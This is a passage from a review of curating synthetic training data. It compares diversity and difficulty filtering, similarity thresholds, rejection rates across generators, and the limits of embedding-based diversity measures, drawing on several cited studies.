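Excluding three topics narrows a dataset, so the last two rows are poor tests of diversity. The cluster limit is a fairer test, but it trailed by only 1.1 points, close to the standard deviation of about one point across five runs on random samples in another part of the study. Most of the diversity results come from only one or a few training runs. Some of the diversity rules did beat random selection.

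Diversity could do little to improve the overall score. Two of the ten benchmarks supplied 83% of the questions, and the researchers chose their main training source because it resembled the larger one. This setup is closer to the familiar tests in *SPARQ*, where difficulty mattered more, than to the unfamiliar ones. Shin and colleagues limit their conclusion to this training procedure and the rules they tried, but their result is still a good reason for a developer with one narrow task to try difficulty filtering first.

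A diversity rule can also leave too little data to learn from. Lingo and Chhajer rejected each new idea whose similarity to an earlier one exceeded a threshold, then trained small classifiers on the accepted ideas. For exam questions, a threshold of 0.85 left 54 training examples, and the classifier had an F1 score of 12.7%. A looser threshold of 0.90 left 164 examples, and the F1 score was 44.9%. They conclude that the main constraint was the amount of data, not its diversity.

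The similarity threshold can't have caused most of this shortage. In the main experiment, the pipeline accepted 919 of 1,000 exam questions at a threshold of 0.85, so loosening it could have added at most 81. The classifier test used only five categories, and most of the accepted questions probably fell outside them. In the packaging data, the generator produced 707 different category labels. A large, varied dataset can therefore still have too few examples of any one kind.

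The result was the opposite for packaging ideas, where the F1 score fell from 30.5% to 14.2% at the looser threshold. But the two scores aren't comparable, because the number of categories also rose from 9 to 22, which made the task harder.

The same threshold can remove very different shares of data depending on the generator. When prompts did not steer the models toward new ideas, a threshold of 0.85 rejected 5.7% of GPT-5-mini's packaging ideas and 30.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. With prompts that did, Claude's rejection rate fell to 11.0%. A developer who sees many rejections should consider changing the prompts before loosening the threshold.

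### What embeddings miss

Most of these methods rely on embeddings, which mainly capture topic and wording. The earlier requests to unlock the user's own phone and a former partner's share most of their words, so an embedding model could easily rate them as near-duplicates, and a similarity threshold would then drop one. But they call for opposite responses, so the dataset needs both. Conversely, requests to reset the passcodes of ten different devices may look varied even though they all test the same rule.

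For alignment data, a developer can label each example with the relevant rule and the right kind of response, then remove near-duplicates only among examples with the same labels. The developer can also set quotas by label so that every rule has examples on both sides of its boundary. The skill counts in *SPARQ* apply a similar idea to mathematics. But if a language model assigns the labels, it will make mistakes, most often on the borderline cases that the quotas are meant to protect.

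Changing the embedding model can also change which dataset looks more diverse. Lingo and Chhajer scored batches of ideas on how surprising and distinct they were, then divided each method's score in the last batch by its score in the first. With one embedding model, their full method kept 28.5% of its initial score and plain generation kept 27.0%. With another, the same ideas gave 28.7% and 32.7%, which reversed the order. A developer should check that a conclusion about diversity holds with at least two embedding models.

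Simple word counts can also be a misleading measure of diversity. He et al. repeatedly retrained a larger model on generated notes from an eye clinic, and the number of distinct words rose from 11,195 to 37,456. Much of the new vocabulary was irrelevant to medicine, while the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common. The researchers detected this loss only because they also counted the terms that eye doctors need.
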